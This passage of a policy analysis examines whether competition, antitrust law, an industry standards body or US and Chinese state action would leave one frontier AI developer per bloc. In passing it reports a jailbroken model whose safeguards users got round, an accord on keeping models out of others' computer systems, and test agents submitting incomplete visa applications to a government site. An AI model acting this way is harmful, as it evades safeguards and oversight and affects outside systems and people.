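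Stanford's AI Index, which declared the gap "effectively closed", is harder to reconcile with Epoch's index. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News*, Stanford found that American and Chinese models had traded the top position several times, but no Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index. Stanford's 2.7 percent gap may be a ratio of Arena-style scores. In the last week of November, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on Arena's general ranking with 1,527 points and Kimi K3 as the best Chinese model with 1,488. The difference is 2.6 percent, but that percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the standard formula for these scores, people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The ranking also puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February, level with Claude Fable 5.2, from November, so it isn't good at detecting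 advances in capability.

Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that many people overestimate how close China is because they mix up model capability with other things, such as electricity supply, talent or downloads. That seems right when counting frontier lineages, because a country could have the most widely used models in the world and still have none within six months of the best.

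### Has the field grown?

On Epoch's scores, nine lineages were within a year of the frontier at the start of 2025: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. A year later there were eight, as Microsoft, Meta and Mistral had dropped out and Moonshot and Z.ai had joined. By September 2026 there were ten, because Meta had returned and Thinking Machines had joined. The group within six months of the frontier grew faster in 2026, from three lineages, all American, to five or six, two of them Chinese.

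The total has been fairly steady, but only six of the original nine were there at every one of these dates. An exit may not be permanent, since Meta's best model went from about 19 months behind at the start of 2026 to about six months behind by August.

New companies are still entering. In October 2026, *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (The Information) reported that three well-known companies from other parts of the Chinese technology industry had begun building their own large language models. It compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, so they are presumably the games company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in the same month that the American company Reflection had unveiled an open model to compete with Chinese ones, and that a former core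 engineer on Tencent's models was raising money for his own start-up. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, but Tencent still trains Hy4 itself, so the investment does not merge the two lineages.

New entrants have increased the number of Chinese developers, but not yet the number of lineages that could plausibly lead China's field. Xiaomi's better model, for example, scored 36 on SuperCLUE in November, about half of Gemini 4 Argon's score.

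## Would market competition alone leave one developer in each bloc?

Competition alone would probably leave a few frontier developers in each bloc rather than one. Training is expensive enough to drive most companies out, but the same three companies have led the American field since 2023, and in September 2026 China had four lineages within a year of the frontier. One developer could still become dominant, depending largely on whether a small lead in AI research would help it gain a larger one.

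### Why the market favours a few large developers

A developer has to pay for chips, data and researchers before it has a model to sell, and again for each new generation, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded from these costs that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. They also pointed to the limited supply of talent, data and computing power, and thought the market might settle on one producer or a small group. They expected intense competition behind the frontier.

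Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that spending on the largest training cluster had been growing about threefold a year, which would lead to a $200 billion cluster by 2030. OpenAI's Stargate plan is larger, with $500 billion of investment and 10 gigawatts of computing capacity according to Infobae, but it covers more than one cluster.

Rising costs would not reduce the number of developers if revenue rose in proportion. Suppose a developer spreads the cost of a $200 billion cluster over four years, at $50 billion a year, and keeps half of its revenue after paying to run its models for customers. It would need $100 billion a year in revenue to cover the cluster. A $300 billion market could then support three developers of equal size, and a fourth would push all of them into loss. If costs and revenue both tripled, there would still be room for three. But if a price war cut the share of revenue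 each developer kept from a half to a quarter, each would need $200 billion, and the $300 billion market would have room for only one.

Revenue seems to be keeping up with investment so far. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that the two were growing at about the same rate, and Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was close to a stock market listing. Investors can also cover losses for years if they expect a large enough market later.

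Epoch AI also projected how many models each year would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, the same fraction as in the compute test for dominance. It projects 11 such models in 2030 if past trends continue, but only three if investment stalls at about $30 billion per cluster and one or two developers keep going. One developer can train several of these models, so there would be fewer lineages than models in both cases. The low figure assumes that AI progress disappoints investors, so it fits poorly with a scenario in which each bloc has one lineage when AI becomes transformative.

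Data from users could favour the leader too. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a flywheel in which a widely used model generates data that improve it, which attracts more users. The flywheel's strength is η/μ_D, where η is roughly how much use improves the model and μ_D is how quickly the data lose their value. When this ratio passes a threshold, the industry tips towards natural monopoly, and the paper argues that training on human feedback and synthetic data pushes the ratio past it. That is plausible for feedback from users but less convincing for synthetic data, which a developer can produce on its own chips without having the most customers.

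The natural-monopoly prediction is now three years old, and the top of the market hasn't narrowed. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader, with Google DeepMind and Anthropic behind it. Those are also the three American developers within three months of the frontier at the end of 2026. A later version of the paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), described fierce competition among the leading companies and said that economies of scale might concentrate the market in future. A wiki summary, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, cites prices close to cost and a 17-month-old company reaching the top as the paper's evidence against monopoly. The low prices show that the companies are competing hard, but they also shrink the margin that pays for several rivals to train their next models.

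### Would a small lead grow?

If better AI speeds up AI research, the leader could use its lead to pull further ahead. A normal month is the progress researchers would make in a month without AI's help. Suppose the leader is 3 normal months ahead and works at twice the normal pace, while its rival works at 1.5 times the normal pace. Over a year, the leader makes 24 normal months of progress and the rival makes 18, so the lead grows to 9 normal months.

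Now suppose instead that the rival gets equally good research systems three months after the leader does, and so follows the same path with that delay. The calendar gap stays at three months. At a pace of 2, the leader makes six normal months of progress in that time, so the capability gap stays at six normal months for as long as the pace holds.

The table continues both cases. The lag is the backward-looking gap used in the twelve-month test for dominance.

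| Time elapsed | Slower rival: capability gap (normal months) | Slower rival: lag (calendar months) | Same path, later: capability gap (normal months) | Same path, later: lag (calendar months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 years | 15 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 3.5 years | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Even against the slower rival, the leader would need three and a half years to become dominant by that test. With a larger difference in pace, such as 3 times the normal pace for the leader and 1.5 times for the rival, it would take 22 months.

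Which case applies depends on why the leader is faster. If it is faster because it has better models, the rival should have similar ones a few months later. The rival might not even have to wait, since its researchers can use the leader's models if they are sold to the public. If the leader is faster because it has many more chips to run its AI researchers on, the rival may never catch up. The leader could also keep its best model for its own staff, giving up revenue for a larger lead.

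The 2026 evidence fits the second case better, at least among the American leaders. The best score on Epoch's index rose by 12.5 points in the thirteen months to September 2026, close to its average rate since 2024. If AI had doubled the pace of research across the industry, and the index had reflected it, the score would have risen by about 30 points. A lasting difference in pace between companies should also have widened the gaps between them. Instead, OpenAI was level with Anthropic in September, and Google had caught up with both by mid-November.

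But this is weak evidence about a period when AI does most of the research, since any speed-up so far has been too small to separate the leaders. Public scores also leave out models that a company keeps for itself. Globaia's higher score for late in the year might mean that progress accelerated sharply in the autumn, but its scale doesn't match Epoch's.

A constant calendar gap could still become decisive if research got fast enough. At 10 times the normal pace, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the normal pace, and the leader might use that advantage to stop its rival from catching up. Infobae reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something like this to his staff in October. In one of his three scenarios for how the race might end, a single developer is the first to build an AI that can improve itself, then cuts its rivals off from the chips they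 need. Altman called this outcome terrible. The developer might cut them off legally by buying several years of chip production, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in keeping its other customers.

### Why trailing developers survive

Following the leader costs less than leading. On Epoch's trend, the compute in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, so matching last year's largest run takes only about 22 percent of the compute in this year's. Better methods reduce the cost further, and the leader's ideas spread through publications, departing staff and the outputs of its models. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, observes that Chinese developers tend to trail American ones by months at a fraction of the cost, and thinks that neither country is likely to keep a decisive lead for long. His argument is about countries, but it seems stronger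 for two companies in the same city, because employees can move between them. It better supports expecting several lineages within a year of the frontier than several at the very front, where the savings from copying disappear.

Open-weight models reduce the cost of following even further. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that the market will end up like the electricity grid, with several providers, near-commodity prices and most of the value going to users. The comparison is imperfect, since the wires of an electricity grid are a textbook natural monopoly. Near-commodity prices would also make it hard for anyone to pay for the next generation of training, unless they had some other reason to train models.

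Some companies do have other reasons. Nvidia profits when more companies run AI models, whoever made them, and it publishes models of its own. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight AI (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, which fits their commercial interests, since all three sell access to closed models and lose pricing power when a free model is nearly as good.

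Investors also help keep several rivals in business. In Vipra and Korinek's 2023 list of backers, Alphabet funds Anthropic while owning Google DeepMind, and Salesforce invests in both Anthropic and Cohere. An investor who can't tell which developer will win can hold a stake in more than one, and a cloud company can earn money by renting servers to a competitor. Tencent's backing of DeepSeek follows the same pattern in China. Hedging will get harder if a single training cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars, because few investors could afford a share in two.

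A second developer can survive only if customers buy from it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a company that adapts a developer's AI model for its own users. The company gets better at this with practice, which gives it a reason to stay with that developer when a competitor arrives. That reason is weaker if its experience carries over to the competitor's model. Much of that experience probably does carry over, because people instruct all of these models in ordinary language.

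A developer that sells its own applications could also try to keep customers by giving competing applications worse access to its models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) examines this risk. Its formal model assumes a single dominant provider, but the paper counts three major providers of models to businesses as of April 2026, so a business that gets poor service from one can go to another.

Most of this applies in China as well. The leading Chinese developers publish many of their models, which helps the others catch up, and Alibaba and Tencent can fund training from their other businesses. But chips are scarce, and even a developer with customers and investors can't train a frontier model without them. A persistent shortage could leave only the companies that stocked up early or have the best supply. If the state decides who gets chips, however, that outcome would not be the result of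 market competition alone.

### Antitrust law and the Standards Authority

American law makes it hard for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to become one developer by agreement or purchase. It forbids mergers that would substantially reduce competition, and a merger between any two of them would be an obvious target for a legal challenge. Competitors can also sue. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had chosen a lawyer to lead its defence in an antitrust trial against Elon Musk, who controls the rival developer xAI.

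The leading companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so they can coordinate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request a ruse, and officials are sceptical too. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety. Officials can point to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Those agreements would matter most for keeping rivals level.

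Much of this argument concerns the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in a July essay (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He modelled it on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They now plan to launch the body without the government by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

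The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules are undecided.

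Meta and Nvidia object that the authority would shield the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Rzeczpospolita's *Miliarderzy zablokowali nadzór nad AI?*, citing Forbes, reports that Musk shared this concern and that he, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each raised the plan with President Trump, who then took no steps to carry it out. All three have money at stake, since Meta and Musk's xAI are trying to catch up with the companies that would write the rules, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone.

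Their objection is still reasonable. A company that sets the tests can choose ones that its own models pass easily, and the cost of testing and audits burdens small developers more than large ones. The publisher of an open-weight model would also struggle to meet a standard that required it to monitor users or withdraw a model after release.

The authority would, however, have much less power than FINRA. Federal law requires most American brokers to join FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business. No law would require AI developers to join the Standards Authority, and the companies have not said how they would enforce its rules. Some of the costs will fall on its opponents anyway. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *US administration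 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

If Meta and Nvidia are right that the authority would keep smaller companies out, it would protect three American lineages, and each would have less to fear from falling behind. If the three also agreed to slow down together, none of them could easily get a year ahead of the others. The authority would therefore make a single dominant lineage harder to achieve, unless the government later used it as the basis for a merger. Altman has discussed a merger in another of his three scenarios, the "Demis plan", which would combine the leading laboratories in one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Infobae describes the Standards Authority as a reduced version of that plan.

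### Which mergers in 2026 removed a lineage?

No merger in 2026 removed a frontier lineage. All eight lineages that were within a year of the frontier in January still existed in September, and each has released a model under its own name since the summer.

The largest deal involving a frontier developer was SpaceX's takeover of xAI. SpaceX had no frontier models of its own, so the number of lineages stayed the same. The deal may have helped Grok survive, since xAI now has a much larger company behind it. Meta's purchase of Manus, which builds AI agents on other developers' models, would not have changed the number either, and the two companies have since separated. Tencent's investment in DeepSeek did not merge their lineages, though it could matter later if Tencent decided that paying for both was wasteful.

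The most recent merger to combine separate research efforts was in 2023, when Google merged its Google Brain team with DeepMind. Google already owned both, so it needed no rival's consent and faced no antitrust fight. A similar merger today would require one owner to control two frontier developers, and no company does.

An undated forum post, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, predicted that the need for scale would force about a dozen companies into two or three groups, such as xAI with Meta, Anthropic with Google and OpenAI with Microsoft, and then into one competitor each for the United States and China. None of those three mergers has happened. One reply gave a good reason to doubt the prediction. It argued that investors will approve a $200 billion training system only after AI has been very successful, and by then each company might be able to pay for its own.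 If AI is less successful, the companies may stop scaling up for a while.

So far, American and European lineages have left the frontier by falling behind, as Microsoft and Mistral did in 2025. One of the three American leaders could also fall behind if its revenue stopped covering its training costs. A larger company might then buy it, since regulators sometimes allow purchases of companies about to fail that they would otherwise block. That would still leave two American leaders, each with more customers and more revenue to pay for its next model.

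## Would Washington reduce the American labs to one?

Washington will probably keep several American lineages and tighten its control over them, unless it decides in an emergency that a single project would be safer or faster. In 2026 the government put heavy pressure on Anthropic, but in late November the company's newest model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. The table lists the government's tools from weakest to strongest. Only compute allocation and a forced merger would directly reduce the number of lineages.

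| Instrument | Use on AI developers in 2026 | Effect on the number of lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Six companies signed one in September | None |
| Procurement | Contracts for many developers, a ban on one | None so far, though a wide boycott could remove a lineage |
| Equity stake | Talk only | None directly, but a stake in one developer could tilt the market |
| Licences and export rules on models | 18 days of controls on two Anthropic models | None if brief; a long ban could push a developer off the frontier |
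| Defense Production Act order | A threat against Anthropic | None, if the order is to supply a model |
| Compute allocation | None | Falls if one developer gets most of the chips |
| Forced merger | None; the President ruled out nationalisation | Falls to one, perhaps a model generation or two later |

### Accords and contracts

The September accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and the administration did not explain how companies should carry it out. Officials added some detail when they met the signatories on 3 December. CNA reported that by the end of January 2027, each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance and to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies also agreed to monitor their models' alignment, so that the models don't get into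 other people's computer systems in unexpected ways.

All six signatories of the accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) train their own models, so it covers six lineages. It was written on the assumption that each company will keep its own board, safety team and auditor. A government that planned to merge them soon would have little reason to want six board committees. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law", which is a fair criticism because it gives the state little control.

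Contracts give the government more leverage, since it can reward some developers and punish others. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes how the government has used them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. If buying from so many suppliers has any effect, it helps lineages survive.

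The Pentagon left Anthropic off the May list because the two had fallen out over how the military could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

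Losing the Pentagon as a customer was not going to put Anthropic out of business. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while the company's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. The dispute may even have helped the company, since Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the announcement.

Hegseth's other order, that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, was far more dangerous to the lineage. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon and rent computing power to Anthropic, so if they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic would have lost much of the compute it needs to train models. A federal judge in California blocked the policy in March and struck it down permanently in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate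 designation, which lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. If both rulings stand, the government can refuse to buy from a developer but can't organise a boycott of that developer on these grounds.

The military also found it hard to do without Anthropic. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to ignore the instruction for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reported that senior officials at the National Security Agency had argued for keeping Anthropic's Mythos model, because without it they would struggle to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. But on 20 November, the day after Anthropic listed on the stock market, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was still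 "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

The Pentagon was able to shut out one developer because others were willing to replace it. With only one American lineage, it would have no alternative supplier if that lineage refused a request or proved unreliable. This gives the military a reason to want several. But an official tired of arguing with companies might prefer a single state-run project, which would impose no terms of service.

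### Equity stakes and export controls

In late September, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalise the leading laboratories, and he said no, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Asked about buying shares in them, he said "I might". His administration has already taken stakes in other companies, including 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counted federal stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

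A stake of that size wouldn't merge the labs. Its effect on competition depends on whether the government holds shares in one developer or in all of them. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that in July Sam Altman discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and suggested that the other leading companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund. A fund with shares in every developer would have an interest in all of them surviving, although it might also welcome weaker competition among them. If the government owned shares in only one, it would be tempted to steer contracts and chips towards it. Tad DeHaven of Cato compares this to a referee with a personal stake in one of the teams.

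The price makes an ordinary purchase of a stake unlikely. Anthropic was worth nearly $2 trillion when it listed, so 5 percent of it would cost almost $100 billion, about ten times what the government had committed to all its corporate stakes by February. A donated stake is more plausible, as is a "golden share" like the one Washington obtained in U.S. Steel, which gives its holder special rights over certain decisions. A golden share could give the government a say over a model's release while leaving the company's lineage separate.

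Export controls give the government a faster way to control a lab. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In an October interview, reported by Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Michael said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model after officials discovered that it was jailbroken, meaning that users could get round its safeguards, and that the controls followed within two hours. He also said export controls were an appropriate way to deal with companies that don't cooperate.

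The June controls were too short to threaten Anthropic's lineage. Even if Anthropic had lost all its revenue for those 18 days, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion, or 5 percent of a year's sales at May's rate. A year-long ban could threaten the lineage, because a developer needs revenue from one model to pay for training the next. Washington could therefore eliminate a lineage unintentionally by punishing one company for long enough. Licensing new models would reduce the number of lineages only if officials refused licences to some developers or the cost of applying drove smaller ones out.

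Michael, the official who has threatened the laboratories most openly, doesn't seem to want fewer developers. In the October interview he worried about the spread of Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and he said he would rather respond by having American alternatives grow, naming Reflection, Thinking Machines and Nvidia's Nemotron (SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*). He conceded that none of them had reached the frontier.

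### Powers that could remove a lineage

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise national defence contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the company. An order to supply Claude on the military's terms would have left Anthropic's lineage in place, perhaps with a military version descended from the same weights. It would also have been awkward to defend in court, because the government would have been calling Claude essential to national defence and its maker a security risk.

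The seizure of data centres in *AI 2027* is a much more aggressive use of the Act. The power to allocate facilities might stretch to ordering cloud companies to serve one developer first. Outright seizure is harder because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Companies would have a good chance of delaying a seizure order in the courts, and a few months could matter a great deal if AI research was accelerating.

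To make one American lab dominant, the government would have to give it most of the country's AI chips and keep its weights and outputs away from the rest. A modest preference for one company wouldn't be enough. Suppose there are six American developers, five of them equal in size, and each can devote the same fraction of its compute to its largest training run. For the leader to be dominant on compute, each of the others must have less than a tenth as much as it does. If the leader's share of the six developers' total compute is x, each rival has (1 − x)/5, which is below x/10 only when x is more than two thirds.

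Washington might be able to do some of this informally. The White House helped get Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and Trump has since said he considered taking a stake in the company. A government with influence over the main supplier of AI chips could ask for favours it couldn't legally order, although Google, which designs its own chips, would be less exposed. On 20 November Trump also promised "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad (Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026)). Such penalties could keep compute inside the country, but they wouldn't determine which company gets it.

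No existing law clearly lets the President order private AI companies to merge, so a merger would need either an act of Congress or the companies' consent. The Defense Production Act makes consent somewhat easier by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out government-approved voluntary agreements. Such an agreement might cover pooling chips, sharing security research and possibly sharing model weights.

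Anthropic's stock market listing has made consent harder to get. The chief executives in *AI 2027* agree not to sue, but a listed company's outside shareholders can sue even if its chief executive doesn't want to. They would have a strong case if the board gave away a company worth nearly $2 trillion. Paying them the market price would cost about twice the $1 trillion annual defence budget.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the new Congress

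On 4 October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members as including Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group has 120 days, until February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee the technology.

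So far its work concerns the companies' conduct rather than their number. At its first meeting it asked the President's science advisers to study three areas, which RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Clayton wants companies to report incidents promptly and may make that mandatory. MeriTalk (2026) reported that he cited as an example Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. Ferguson ridiculed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, so he would be an odd choice if the group intended to merge them.

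The Congress elected on 3 November will receive the recommendations. On 4 November, Michael promised a conference that the task force would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI laboratories. He said the aim was to build public confidence, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). The administration evidently hopes to keep Congress from regulating the laboratories. Congress could pass a licensing law or authorise a national project, but Trump can veto either until January 2029, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. Consolidation by law before then would probably require his support.

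### Would one project be better?

Washington might still choose a single project if it believed that would be safer. Forethought's December 2024 essay weighs the main arguments and concludes, with much uncertainty, that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good. Some of its assumptions look different after the events of 2026.

One argument for merging is that companies in a race have a reason to skimp on safety to release first, and a single project would mostly remove that pressure inside the bloc. Forethought replies that competition also has benefits, since rivals examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible, and that regulation could restrain the worst of the racing. The point about regulation has weakened, since at the end of 2026 federal oversight consists mainly of a voluntary accord, and Trump still opposes regulation because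 he thinks it could put companies out of business. However, a government that can't regulate several companies well might not run a single project well either, and Forethought expects the quality of both arrangements to depend heavily on the government.

Pooling compute is supposed to lengthen the American lead over China so that the project could slow down at the most dangerous stage. The gain may be smaller than it sounds. The merger in *AI 2027* multiplies the leader's compute by 2.5, which is worth a little over four months on IFP's figures. Beijing could cancel some of that by merging its own laboratories, and Forethought also worries that China might blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would reduce the gain further. It would also be politically difficult to stop a government project created to beat China, even if there were time to do so.

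The arguments about security are closer. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would attack it harder and probably earlier, and a very large project could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. Forethought thinks Washington could instead secure several companies, by protecting them itself or requiring them to improve their security. Michael's position in October was less ambitious. After citing a case in which an OpenAI employee had installed a listening device, he called for companies to be more vigilant rather than for more government control. If that remains the policy, the security argument for a state project gets stronger, because the alternative is private companies guarding themselves against foreign intelligence services.

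Forethought concludes against merging the labs, mainly because a merger would concentrate power. A single project would face less outside scrutiny and have no commercial reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closely tied to the government, because a President can supervise one project much more closely than six. Officials could limit this concentration of power by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby. But they could withdraw those rules later, whereas a company with real competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

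How much weight this deserves depends on how likely catastrophe from misalignment is. Forethought puts it below 10 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger would cut that risk by a tenth and add two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent should oppose the merger, because it would remove one point of risk and add two. For someone who puts it at 50 percent, the merger would remove five points and add two, so it looks worthwhile. A supporter of merging could therefore accept most of Forethought's analysis and reject its conclusion. The weakest part of the case for merging is the assumption that it would reduce misalignment risk at all, which Forethought doubts because it expects China to respond by speeding up.

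### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people think the debate is pointless because the government will take over anyway. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Forethought considers centralisation plausible but not inevitable, and answers three arguments for inevitability.

Rising training costs won't reduce the field to one developer as long as revenue keeps pace. Forethought takes more seriously the possibility that the first developer to automate AI research gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it. One remedy it proposes is to require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute behind its best one. On IFP's figures, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a lead of about 11 months, so the rule would keep the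 leader just short of dominance. But a rival that built its products on those weights would join the leader's lineage. The rule might spread power among more companies, as Forethought intends, while leaving them all exposed to any misalignment in their common ancestor.

Even if national security forces the government to get involved, as the remaining argument holds, it need not merge the labs. The events of 2026 fit the prediction of soft nationalization better than the prediction of a takeover. Washington used contracts, export controls and a designation against Anthropic, and discussed equity, while at least six American lineages kept competing.

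That record comes from a period when AI was not yet transformative and the American lead was comfortable. In *AI 2027*, the President starts merging companies only when the lead is in danger. If a Chinese model overtook the American ones, or an American company's AI killed people in an attack, a single project could look urgent within weeks. The two-hour export order suggests this administration can move quickly. Legal obstacles would still matter, but judges tend to give the President more room in an emergency than in a contract dispute.

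### Would allies keep a lineage of their own?

If Washington merged the American labs, the US-led bloc would still include the French developer Mistral. On Epoch's September scores, Mistral was about 17 months behind the leader, so it would need to close the gap by at least five months to stop the American project from being dominant.

Money and talent might be available in Europe, but compute is scarcer. By Segal's figures for May 2025, countries other than the United States and China had about 10 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance. An American project that used all of its country's 75 percent would be dominant on compute over any rival with less than 7.5 percent. To reach 7.5 percent, the other countries would have to pool three quarters of their total, which includes clusters that American companies own. Washington could make this harder by refusing export licences for chips,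 or by carrying out Trump's threat against companies that build data centres abroad.

Allies have some leverage in return, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Allies have a growing reason to use that leverage. The June export order covered friendly countries as well as hostile ones, so a hospital in Paris lost access to Anthropic's two newest models on the same day as everyone else. Trump said "there really is no third place" in AI behind the United States and China when he promised penalties for building abroad.

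A joint project would be one way to give allies a share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a US-led allied partnership, which would still produce one lineage for the whole bloc, so a flaw in its models would reach every member. But officials from several countries could inspect the models and object, which they could not do in a purely American project, and this would answer part of Forethought's worry about concentrated power. An allied project without the United States would create a second lineage and preserve more diversity, but it would have to start from Mistral's position, with a small share of the world's chips. Nothing in the US government's conduct in 2026 suggests that it is about to offer allies a partnership, and no group of allies has enough compute to make its own project competitive soon.

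An ally can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but most of the best ones are Chinese. A merged American project would have little reason to publish its weights, and the companies that might have published theirs would no longer be training their own models. Allies that wanted a strong model under their own control could then end up running one from the China-led bloc.

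## Would Beijing reduce the Chinese labs to one?

Beijing could merge its leading labs more easily than Washington could, and a shortage of advanced chips gives it a stronger reason to. So far it has kept them competing. In 2026 the Chinese government invested in labs, approved their purchases of foreign chips and restricted their researchers' travel, but none of these measures ended a lineage. Its plans for computing power and data are also based on many companies using these resources.

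### How the state steers its labs

The state exerts much of its influence through funding. A national AI fund and large state companies invest in developers, and provinces and cities have their own investment funds. Several cities, including Shanghai and Shenzhen, also issue vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. This support tends to keep more developers in business, because each local government funds companies in its own area.

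The state can also get a say in a company without investing much. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a seat on its board. Such a stake, like an American golden share, leaves the company's AI lineage separate.

Chip approvals are more dangerous to a lineage, because Chinese companies need permission from both Beijing and Washington to buy Nvidia's advanced chips. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reported that Beijing authorised DeepSeek early in the year to buy the H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Washington had allowed limited sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent a few weeks before. Beijing could push a developer off the frontier by refusing approval, without ordering it to close, but there is no public sign that it has used approvals this way.

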